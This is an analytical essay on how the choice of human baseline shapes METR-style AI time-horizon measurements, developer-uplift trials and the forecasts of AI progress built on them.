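METR considers the 1.5 hours artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. The HCAST paper says, in a passage Witkin quotes, that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers are confident they can do. Baseliners working outside their specialty probably failed more often than they would in their jobs.

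*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis, argues that the imperfect human data are still worth using. METR's ordinary horizons hold agents to the same success rate on every task, regardless of length. People become less reliable as tasks get longer, so an agent could fall short of 80% on day-long tasks and still do better than the people in the study. Comparing the agent's success rate with theirs at each task length would show this.

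Comparing an agent's success rate with the human success rate is sensible, but the result depends heavily on which failures count. Suppose ten people attempt a long task. Four succeed, three quit within an hour to try something else, and three work until the time limit without finishing. The human success rate is 40% if everyone counts and 57% (four out of seven) without the early quitters. An agent that succeeds half the time is above the first rate but below the second. METR could narrow this gap by paying people enough to persist on hard tasks, though long attempts would then cost even more.

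For now, the 1.5-hour figure is best read as describing what these contractors did under this pay scheme. It underestimates what they could do if they had good reason to finish. But that doesn't mean they could all complete eight-hour tasks, since some presumably tried hard and failed.

### Estimated lengths

When a task has no usable times, a METR researcher may estimate its length by consulting an expert, comparing it with similar tasks that people have completed, or looking at how long someone took to check that the task worked.

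METR measured the accuracy of these estimates in March 2026, using tasks that had both an estimate and later successful attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for single attempts by baseliners. METR's model treats the errors as log-normal, so the factor that covers 80% of cases is

exp(1.28 × s)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error. METR puts s at 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78/√n for the geometric mean of n successful attempts. This gives:

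| Source of the task length | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| 1 successful attempt | 2.7 |
| 2 successful attempts | 2.0 |
| 4 successful attempts | 1.6 |

A task estimated at eight hours could actually take anywhere from about two to 30 hours. A single successful attempt is therefore a better guide to its length than an estimate, and four are much better.

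The estimates that METR relies on may be less accurate than this. Accuracy could be checked only on tasks that at least one baseliner had completed, but METR needs some of its estimates because everyone who tried the task failed. The length of those tasks is probably harder to guess.

They also matter most for the best agents. METR paid for at most eight hours, so any longer task length is probably an estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites the guesswork in long tasks as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. Cotra works at METR and had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, so she was not trying to explain away an unwelcome result. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

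Language models can estimate how long tasks take people much more cheaply, as in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, but their estimates may be less accurate. Its author independently estimated the times for three of the tasks, and the models' estimates were considerably higher, especially for high target scores. Three tasks is a very small sample, and the author's figures are also estimates, so nobody knows how long the tasks really take people.

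### Correcting for noise

Random errors in task lengths tend to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest agents rather than simply cancelling out. METR's suite in March had few very long tasks and none over 30 hours, and some of the tasks at the top of its range are probably there because somebody overestimated their length. If a six-hour task is labeled as 23 hours, an agent that completes it gets credit for a 23-hour task.

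The 80% horizon is more sensitive to the opposite mistake, underestimating how long a task takes humans. If a six-hour task is labeled as 90 minutes, an agent that fails it looks unreliable at short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon.

The simpler of the two corrections METR tried was to cap task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The cap can't correct a two-hour task labeled as six hours, so it probably removes only part of the bias.

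The other correction, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts by making the data worse. METR added random errors to the task lengths, recalculated the horizons on 200 altered datasets for each level of noise, and measured how quickly the horizons rose as the noise increased. It then followed that trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would have been without the noise already in the data:

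corrected horizon = observed horizon × exp(−β)

β measures how quickly the horizon rises when METR adds noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contained raised the 50% horizon by about 57% on average. Removing that much noise therefore means dividing by 1.57, which lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Removing the noise raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

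The correction also made METR's results less dependent on its choice of curve. Before the correction, four versions of the statistical model gave estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranging from about 8 hours to 12 hours. Afterwards, all four estimates were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

This agreement is encouraging, but all four versions rely on the same assumptions about the noise. In individual simulations, the extra noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it, so METR can't rule out a true reduction of between zero and 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, because those horizons were further from the end of the suite.

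### Tasks too long to time

The problem gets harder with METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, because its tasks are much longer, according to Newsroom America. Baselines for these tasks have to rely more on expert judgment because timing people on them is so expensive.

At $75 an hour with HCAST's bonuses, a human baseline for a 40-hour task would cost $39,000 if ten people each worked on it for 40 hours and four succeeded: $30,000 in wages, $6,000 in success bonuses and $3,000 for the speed bonus. A hundred such tasks would cost nearly $4 million. METR would also have to find people willing to spend a week on each attempt. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* writes that even the incomplete baselines in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years.

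If estimates for these tasks are as accurate as METR's earlier ones, 80% will fall within a factor of about four of the actual time. A task estimated at 100 hours could then easily take people 25 hours or 400. Averaging over many tasks would reduce the random part of this error, but it would not correct a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate long projects. Without timed attempts, researchers would have no direct way to detect that tendency.

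A cheaper approach would be to time people on a few long tasks and use the results to check the estimates for the rest. Even five or ten completed tasks could reveal a large consistent error, though not a small one.

### Putting the failures back

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, published on November 29, 2026, includes failed human attempts and the uncertainty in human times. Counting the failures raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. That is a substantial change for a decision about how to average, but it is small next to METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. (Doubling times are much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.)

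METR calculated its confidence intervals for models' horizons as if task lengths were known exactly. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in human times, those intervals widened by only 14%, because they were already wide and random errors on individual tasks partly average out across the suite. This bears on one of Witkin's strongest criticisms, that intervals for the human times themselves would be "enormous" because METR had only a few attempts per task and many came from the same people.

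Witkin's objection still applies to errors that all the baseliners share. If METR's contractors were consistently slower than the reference population, because of hourly pay or for some other reason, the intervals would not show it.

The reanalysis raises Opus 4.6's horizon, while METR's noise correction lowers it. Increasing the corrected figure of 7 hours and 38 minutes by 28% to 47% gives roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below the original 12. This calculation is rough because the two adjustments come from separate analyses and may overlap. The noise correction is small for older models, so it offsets little of the increase from counting failures. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, for example, would become about three hours.

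## Which tools the humans may use

Every human baseline depends on a rule about tools. METR's contractors, for example, worked on HCAST tasks without AI tools, and their times would probably have been different with them. Evaluators can give the person and the agent the same machine, files and programs, or they can let each work with the usual tools, so a programmer might use a favorite editor while the agent uses a command line.

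### The same tools can help one side more

Giving humans and agents the same tools can favor one side, because a tool can be far more useful to one than to the other. Suppose the task is to find out why a web server keeps crashing, and both sides get only a command line. The agent normally works this way, but a programmer who is used to a graphical editor with a built-in debugger has to search the logs by typing commands. The programmer therefore takes longer, which makes the agent look more capable.

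HCAST, where people worked in the agents' environment, is fairly close to this example. Kwa and colleagues report that editing text from a command line is enough to solve every task. Many software engineers use a command line every day, so the handicap may have been small.

On a graphical task, restricting tools can handicap the agent instead of the human. Suppose the task is to copy 200 expenses from scanned receipts into a spreadsheet, using only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. An office worker would normally do it this way. The agent has to take a screenshot, work out where to click, click, and repeat, although with a command line it could fill in the whole sheet with a short script. An employer who would allow the script learns little from the agent's score without it.

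Agents can also be more familiar with some tools than others. AppSci-Bench's own scaffolding makes models do all their coding through a command line, while AI companies tune their models to the editing and search tools in their own products. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% with the benchmark's scaffolding and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse in Claude Code than with the benchmark's scaffolding, unless it was told to test and improve its work, in which case it did much better. The benchmark's usage limits also didn't apply in the companies' products, so Srivastava and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to familiar tools.

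Giving people the same tools as the agent is better for finding out what each can do with the same resources, while letting people use their customary tools is better for predicting what would happen at work. Neither rule is easy to apply when the tool is an AI model. Giving a person a model makes the tools more equal in one sense, but the model is also what is being tested.

### Four rules on AI help

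The rules on whether the humans may use AI vary a lot, even between benchmarks that METR combines into one time horizon. The last column of the table assumes that AI makes people faster or better at the task.

| Benchmark | AI help for people | Effect on the agent's apparent ability |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Forbidden | Higher than if people had AI, because tasks take them longer |
| RE-Bench | Allowed | Lower than if people had no AI, because the pass mark is higher |
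| AppSci-Bench | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | Lower than if people had no AI, because their scores are higher |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | None for the imagined researcher | Higher than if the researcher had AI, because the estimated times are longer |

If AI help made people 1.5 times as fast on every HCAST task, an agent's 60-minute horizon would become 40 minutes. In practice, AI would help more on some tasks than on others. Suppose two tasks each take an unaided person two hours, and the agent can do only one of them. With the agent's help, a person might finish that one in half an hour, mostly spent checking the result, but still need two hours for the other.

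An evaluator using aided times would then record that the agent succeeded on a half-hour task and failed on a two-hour task. The half-hour task is shorter only because the agent can do it, yet the agent would seem to struggle with longer tasks. A time horizon based on aided times is therefore partly circular, because the agent's ability affects the measure of difficulty.

RE-Bench fixes the length of each task at eight hours, so AI help raises the pass mark instead. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the human scores upwards. METR's time horizon therefore combines unaided times from HCAST with aided scores from RE-Bench. The mismatch probably matters little, since RE-Bench supplied only seven of the 170 tasks in the original suite and the AI tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

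On AppSci-Bench, the people and the agent had the same model, so the comparison is closer to a test of what a person adds to the model than to a test of people against AI. But the people had Claude Code and the agent had the benchmark's own scaffolding, so some of the people's narrow lead could come from better software.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* has the most detailed tool rules of the four, although they apply to an imagined researcher and not to real participants. The researcher can search the web, use ordinary code completion and run experiments on a graphics card without a time limit, but gets only five scored submissions. The researcher can't use AI chat, AI code completion or coding agents. A study with real people would have to settle further cases, such as whether participants may read the AI-written summaries that now often appear above search results.

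The tool rule is clear, but the time estimates are uncertain. Estimates from four language models sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the author's own were about three to eight times lower. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 37.7 hours on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what AI help would change, because errors in the estimates could easily be larger than the effect of any tool rule.

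### A standard that moves

If people with the latest AI tools are the baseline, it rises whenever a better model comes out. An invented benchmark shows what this does to the results:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working alone | 40% | 60% |
| Unaided people | 50% | 50% |
| People with current AI tools | 60% | 80% |
| People with 2025 AI tools | 60% | 60% |

The agent has gone from ten points behind unaided people to ten points ahead of them. It is 20 points behind people using each year's current tools in both years, so by that comparison it seems to have made no progress. It has caught up with people using the 2025 tools. All three statements are true, so a claim that an agent has reached "human level" needs to include which tools the humans had.

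A baseline of people working without AI doesn't shift as AI tools change, but fewer and fewer people work that way. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026) and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Both surveys involve companies that sell AI, and people interested in AI may be more likely to respond. Still, a baseline of scientists working without AI no longer represents how a large share of them work.

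Anthropic's study also shows that a control group may still have help from AI. It randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code and compared them with others who didn't get it. Among those with access, 34% used AI to clean data and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. These results show the effect of offering a coding agent to people when many of them can already use AI, which could be much smaller than the difference between working with AI and working without it.

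### The 2025 trial with open-source developers

The best-known comparison of aided and unaided professionals is METR's randomized trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared the completion times.

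Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI was making them faster.

Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers can't easily explain the result. Random assignment also stopped them from saving the easiest tasks for one condition. These two features make the trial much better evidence than a survey asking people how much time they save.

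The result implies that AI help doesn't always make a human baseline harder to beat. If METR had based task lengths on these developers' times with AI, the tasks would have counted as 19% longer than without it, and an agent that completed them would have looked more capable.

But the trial covered people working on code they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. A newcomer might benefit more, since an AI model can explain code that a maintainer already understands. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI tools slowed down the experts on RE-Bench, who were outsiders to their tasks. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, considers the slowdown plausible for the selected tasks and the models of the time, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but worries that readers will apply it more widely.

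### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results. Converted to a task that takes an hour without AI, they are:

| Group | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
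|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 developers | 71 minutes | 61 to 83 minutes |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 minutes |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 minutes |

The later results suggest that AI had started to save time, but both intervals are consistent with no effect. METR also thinks the trial missed much of the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

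A few such tasks can make a big difference. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary jobs that each take two hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two special jobs that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If the developer submits only the ordinary jobs, the trial would find a time saving of 10%. Across all ten jobs, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%.

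But part of that saving may not be real, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either of the special jobs. In a May 2026 note, METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before, on the new tasks they choose because they have AI, and in the value of their work. These three can differ a great deal.

Lower pay made the selection problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but only $50 in the second, so participants had less reason to give up AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so even an accurate comparison of times would miss part of the effect.

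METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, while describing the trial method as unreliable. This is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, since the refusals and withheld tasks probably hide time savings and participants reported being faster. The data are much weaker evidence about its size, and METR calls them "only very weak evidence" on that point.

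Asking people directly avoids the refusals but brings back the problem of people misjudging their own speed. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey had separate questions about speed and value, and METR (2026) defines value as what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. METR is skeptical that the gains were as large as reported.

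Anyone recruiting people for an unaided baseline now faces similar difficulties. The programmers who agree to give up AI may be those who rely on it least, and they could be better than average at working without it. Those who normally use AI may be out of practice, and therefore slower than unaided programmers were a few years ago. Researchers can't tell from completion times alone which of these opposing effects is larger.

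### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR's next design gave every participant AI. The pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible.

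People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design deals with two problems from the earlier trial, because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could withhold a task that seemed too unpleasant to do by hand.

When people's progress has slowed down, a small improvement in results can look like a large saving of time, so the 1.8-times speed-up does not mean that the people with Fable 5 produced work that was 1.8 times as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. A Fable 5 group that reached 52% after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, although it was only two percentage points ahead then.

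The pilot also used only one task, and a script's running time is easy to measure. A model that helps people make a program faster may help them less with choosing what to research. METR also counted active human time, which can differ from elapsed time. A model that works longer without supervision could save its user several hours of attention even if the project takes just as long to finish.

The main limitation is that both groups had AI, so the result doesn't show how much faster either group was than unaided people, or how well Fable 5 would have done alone.

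### What each baseline has going for it

The main argument for an unaided baseline is that it keeps the human and AI contributions separate, as misuse trials require. It also lets researchers compare agents from different years against the same people. METR, for example, can keep using its existing HCAST times, because later changes in working habits don't alter how long its contractors took.

The difficulty is greater for new tasks, particularly the week-long ones that evaluators need for the best agents. Someone who might agree to work without AI for an afternoon may not agree to do so for a month. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay, but shorter experiments can't measure how long people take on very long tasks.

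Supporters of an aided baseline can reply that employers now choose between an agent working alone and a programmer who has the same agent. If the programmer adds a lot, the job still needs a person, even if the agent easily beats unaided people. But this baseline measures skill at using AI as well as skill at the task, and it can go out of date within months. A result is hard to interpret later unless the researchers record which model people used, in which software, and how much practice they had with it.

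An older-model baseline, as in METR's pilot, avoids much of the recruitment problem and stays fixed. It works well for measuring how much a new model adds for people who already use AI. Researchers could also try to link several such comparisons. If a later model made people twice as fast as Fable 5 did, multiplying by Fable 5's 1.8-times speedup over Opus 4.6 would suggest that the later model made them 3.6 times as fast as Opus 4.6 did.

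Multiplying the speed-ups works only if they hold at different levels of performance. The later comparison would presumably use the score that people reach after eight hours with Fable 5, which is likely to be higher than the score in the pilot. Even many such comparisons would not show how people with Opus 4.6 compare with people who have no AI, so at least one comparison with unaided people would still be necessary.

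Companies may also withdraw an older model from service. Researchers could avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights, which they can keep and run themselves. People might be reluctant to use it once it is several years old, but they would probably prefer it to no AI.

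## How the baseline changes forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's chart of time horizons. A forecaster measures how quickly the horizon of the best agents has been doubling, then extends the line to a milestone, such as tasks that take a person a month. The chart's vertical axis shows how long tasks take people, so timing other people instead of METR's contractors produces a different line. The new line may be higher or lower with the same slope, or it may have a different slope. A change of slope matters more for distant milestones.

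### Doubling times so far

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this doubling time more than any single model's horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together, and the doubling time hardly changes.

Progress then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, and its new estimates for 14 models mostly lay within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that horizons on that suite were growing about tenfold a year (equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a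 year before 2024.

METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, seems to confirm the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Doubling times for single years are rough because each depends on a few models. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt estimated 185.

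### People who are faster by a constant factor

Suppose the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months. After T months it is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

and it reaches a target H when

T = D × log₂(H/h₀)

Now suppose that another group of people takes c times as long on every task. For people who are five times as fast, c is 1/5. Every agent's horizon changes by the same factor c, so the starting point becomes c × h₀. The horizon still doubles every D months, but it reaches the target when

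T = D × log₂(H/(c × h₀)) = D × log₂(H/h₀) + D × log₂(1/c)

The extra term, D × log₂(1/c), is the delay. It doesn't depend on the target, so a one-week milestone and a one-year milestone move by the same number of months.

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If that ratio held for tasks of every length, measuring in maintainers' time would delay each milestone as follows:

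| How much faster the people are | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 times | 15 months | 29 months |

The faster AI progresses, the less a constant-factor error in agents' time horizons shifts forecast dates. An 18-fold error shifted them by almost two and a half years at the original paper's doubling time, and shifts them by 15 months at the current one. But estimates of what agents can do today are still off by the full factor. If maintainers were 18 times as fast as contractors, an agent with a 40-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of only 2.2 hours in maintainers' time.

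### People who are faster on some tasks than others

The gap between two groups may also depend on how long the task is. A simple way to describe this is

t′ = a × t^γ

where t is the time METR recorded, t′ is the other group's time, and a and γ are constants. If γ is below 1, the other group has its greatest advantage on long tasks. If γ is above 1, its advantage is greatest on short ones.

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and the other group needs a × h^γ for those tasks, so that is the agent's new horizon. Taking logarithms gives

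log₂ h′ = log₂ a + γ × log₂ h

The old horizon gains one doubling every D months, so log₂ h rises by 1 in that time. The new one rises by only γ, and its doubling time is

D′ = D/γ

With γ = 0.8, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.5 months. The constant a only moves the line up or down, like c above.

If both groups took the same time on one-minute tasks, then with γ = 0.8 the other group would be 2.3 times as fast on tasks recorded as one hour and 4.5 times as fast on tasks recorded as 30 hours. The forecast date shifts more when the target horizon is further from the starting one. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings, which is 27 months at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one.

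### A benchmark on which the slope did change

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using published scores for models from late 2023 through 2024. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code a little. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. If the choice of human baseline explained the whole difference, γ would be 143/70, or about 2.

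Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too short for contractors on the easier issues. This could steepen the trend line. Suppose one model can handle issues that take a maintainer five minutes, and a later one can handle issues that take four hours. In maintainers' time, the horizon has grown 48-fold. On METR's own code, contractors needed roughly 80 extra minutes. If they needed 80 extra minutes on these issues too, the horizon in contractors' time would have grown from 85 minutes to 320, less than fourfold.

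The choice of people may not fully explain the difference in slope. SWE-bench Verified is public, and companies compete on it, so some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of problem. Its time estimates also come in only four bands. Still, the comparison shows that forecasters can't assume the slope will be the same on another benchmark with another kind of human time. If both trends continue, going from one hour to 167 hours would take 2.9 years at the slower rate and 1.4 years at the faster one.

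If outsiders always need about 80 extra minutes, the delays of 8 to 15 months calculated above are also far too long. On jobs like those in METR's repository, horizons would compare like this:

| Horizon in contractors' time | Horizon in maintainers' time | Growth in maintainers' time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | — |
| 4 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4 times |
| 8 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2.5 times |
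| 16 hours | 14 hours 40 minutes | 2.2 times |

The agent's horizon is much shorter in maintainers' time at first, but most of the gap then closes. By the time the horizon reaches 167 hours, a fixed difference of 80 minutes hardly matters, and the delay is about one day at the current rate of progress. If long jobs instead require much more knowledge of the workplace, insiders could still be five times as fast on a month-long project, and the delay would still be eight months. METR's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the contractor times come from only four short jobs.

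### How robust METR's slope is

Witkin argues that the errors in METR's human times are uneven, which would mean they don't simply cancel out of the trend. METR's defenders can point to its time horizons page, which reports similar exponential trends on benchmarks in other domains, though with very different horizons. In a reply quoted by Transformer, an AI news site, Witkin points out that many of the human times on those benchmarks are also annotators' guesses, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. Because the benchmarks share these sources of error, their agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than it seems.

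Witkin is right that these benchmarks are not independent evidence. But an error shared by all of them changes the slope only if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or if it has grown over time. If annotators guessed twice the true length of every task, the doubling time would not change. Tuning is a more serious problem, since companies may do more of it each year.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis provides more direct evidence: doubling times changed by less than 10%. The largest change in the horizons, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

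Changing the human baseline has little effect on the slope, partly because METR's data cover such a wide range. Horizons grew by a factor of about 21,600, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be 10% too short only if METR had overestimated human times by two and a half times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners supplied the times for harder tasks. If they did, a typical contractor would need longer than METR recorded, mainly on the long tasks. γ would then be above 1, and progress measured in typical contractors' time would be faster than METR's trend. For example, if a typical contractor matches the recorded time on one-minute tasks but needs twice as long on eight-hour ones, γ is about 1.11, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.2 months.

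The recent trend is much easier to distort than the long one, because it covers a smaller range. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and the best agents are now at about 40 hours, which is 4.5 doublings. If METR's estimates are right for the two-hour tasks but twice the true length for the week-long ones, the real growth is only 3.5 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be about 4.6 months. If its estimates for the week-long tasks are half the true length, the doubling time should be about 2.9 months. Errors of this size are quite possible, since TH2 relies more on expert judgment for its longest tasks, and ErnestScribbler's result for the older data doesn't rule them out.

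Mistakes in the analysis can also affect some models more than others. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical model that had raised the horizons of recent AI models by more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon had seemed to double every four months for two years, lowering only the last model's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to about 4.2 months.

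### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Success on tidy benchmark tasks may also grow faster than success on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies. The METR-style horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

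A constant 33- to 41-fold gap would delay milestones by 18 to 19 months at the current rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If so, the delay would grow too.

The size of the gap is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over to this kind of work. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. METR's trend implies only about one doubling between June and October, so a little noise at either end could make the growth look much faster or slower. The comparison also uses extrapolated horizons, and METR might have obtained different figures if it had run the models on its tasks.

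Kwa and colleagues looked for such a slowdown in their own data and found none. They scored HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the gap between messier and tidier tasks is constant, although even METR's messier tasks are probably much tidier than a research project at OpenAI.

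### Converting human time into difficulty

The formula with a single γ assumes that two groups' times are related in the same way at every task length. Human time does not convert into difficulty for an AI that regularly. The curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

To check that this wasn't due to overfitting, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models.

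Horizons can therefore rise quickly through a flat stretch even when ability improves little. Many models of the GPT-4 era were in that stretch, and a forecaster who measured the doubling time only from them could be misled. The long-run trend is a safer basis for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, which they call an empirical result because release dates are not used to fit the horizons.

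They also calculated an ability score for each model directly from the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, as in a standardized test. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The chart is therefore a good record of how much models have improved on these tasks, and this measure of improvement hardly depends on the human baseline. The baseline is needed to convert ability into hours of human work.

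Forecasts of week-long and month-long horizons depend on how much harder tasks get as they get longer, which nobody has measured at those lengths. METR's older suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why each doubling of human time should keep adding the same amount of difficulty beyond that point. If ability keeps improving at its present rate and each doubling adds half as much difficulty beyond 30 hours, horizons will double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. If each doubling adds twice as much, they will double every 7.2 months.

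Even perfectly measured human completion times would leave the shape of the trend uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### When agents become more reliable than people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon relative to METR's baseliners, as the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than they are. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

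This human-reliability horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Extending both trends as exponentials, the analysis projected a one-month horizon in December 2026 on the new measure and in November 2030 on METR's. (A month here seems to mean about 730 hours, since that is roughly where the fitted human success rate falls to the 3% that the analysis gives for one month. METR counts a month as 167 working hours.)

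The measure finds the point where two success curves cross. Let the agent have a 50% horizon h and slope β, and let people have a 50% horizon k and slope δ. Setting the two success rates equal gives

log t = (β log h − δ log k)/(β − δ)

where t is the task length at the crossing. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between the slopes, so t can become enormous when they are close. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5. The agent in this invented example has a 50% horizon of three hours in every row:

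| Agent's slope | Agent is more reliable than people on tasks up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours |
| 0.75 | 12 hours |
| 0.6 | 96 hours |
| 0.5 | Any length |

As the slope falls, the human-reliability horizon rises from six hours to infinity, even though the agent's 50% horizon stays at three hours. The agent's success rate also falls on every task shorter than three hours. On a 15-minute task, for example, it is 92% with a slope of 1 and 82% with a slope of 0.6.

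In practice, the slopes are noisy, and a small change in either one can outweigh everything else in the calculation. This presumably explains the figure for one Claude model in the title of a discussion of the measure, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That horizon is more than 800,000 years, while METR's baseliners worked for at most eight hours.

The measure's author agrees that METR needs better human baselines, but defends the forecast of when agents will overtake people. In the original analysis, this date depended only moderately on how good the people were:

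| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date when agents become more reliable at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's baseliners) | September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | April 2027 |

In the later discussion, the author estimates that a stronger baseline would move the date when agents overtake people at every task length from early to late 2026. The date depends much more on the type of curve. Both 2026 dates come from a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. With an exponential curve, agents would never overtake people at every length, and extending the trend in agents' slopes gives a date around 2029. The statistical comparison favored the hyperbolic curve, but it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to such choices.

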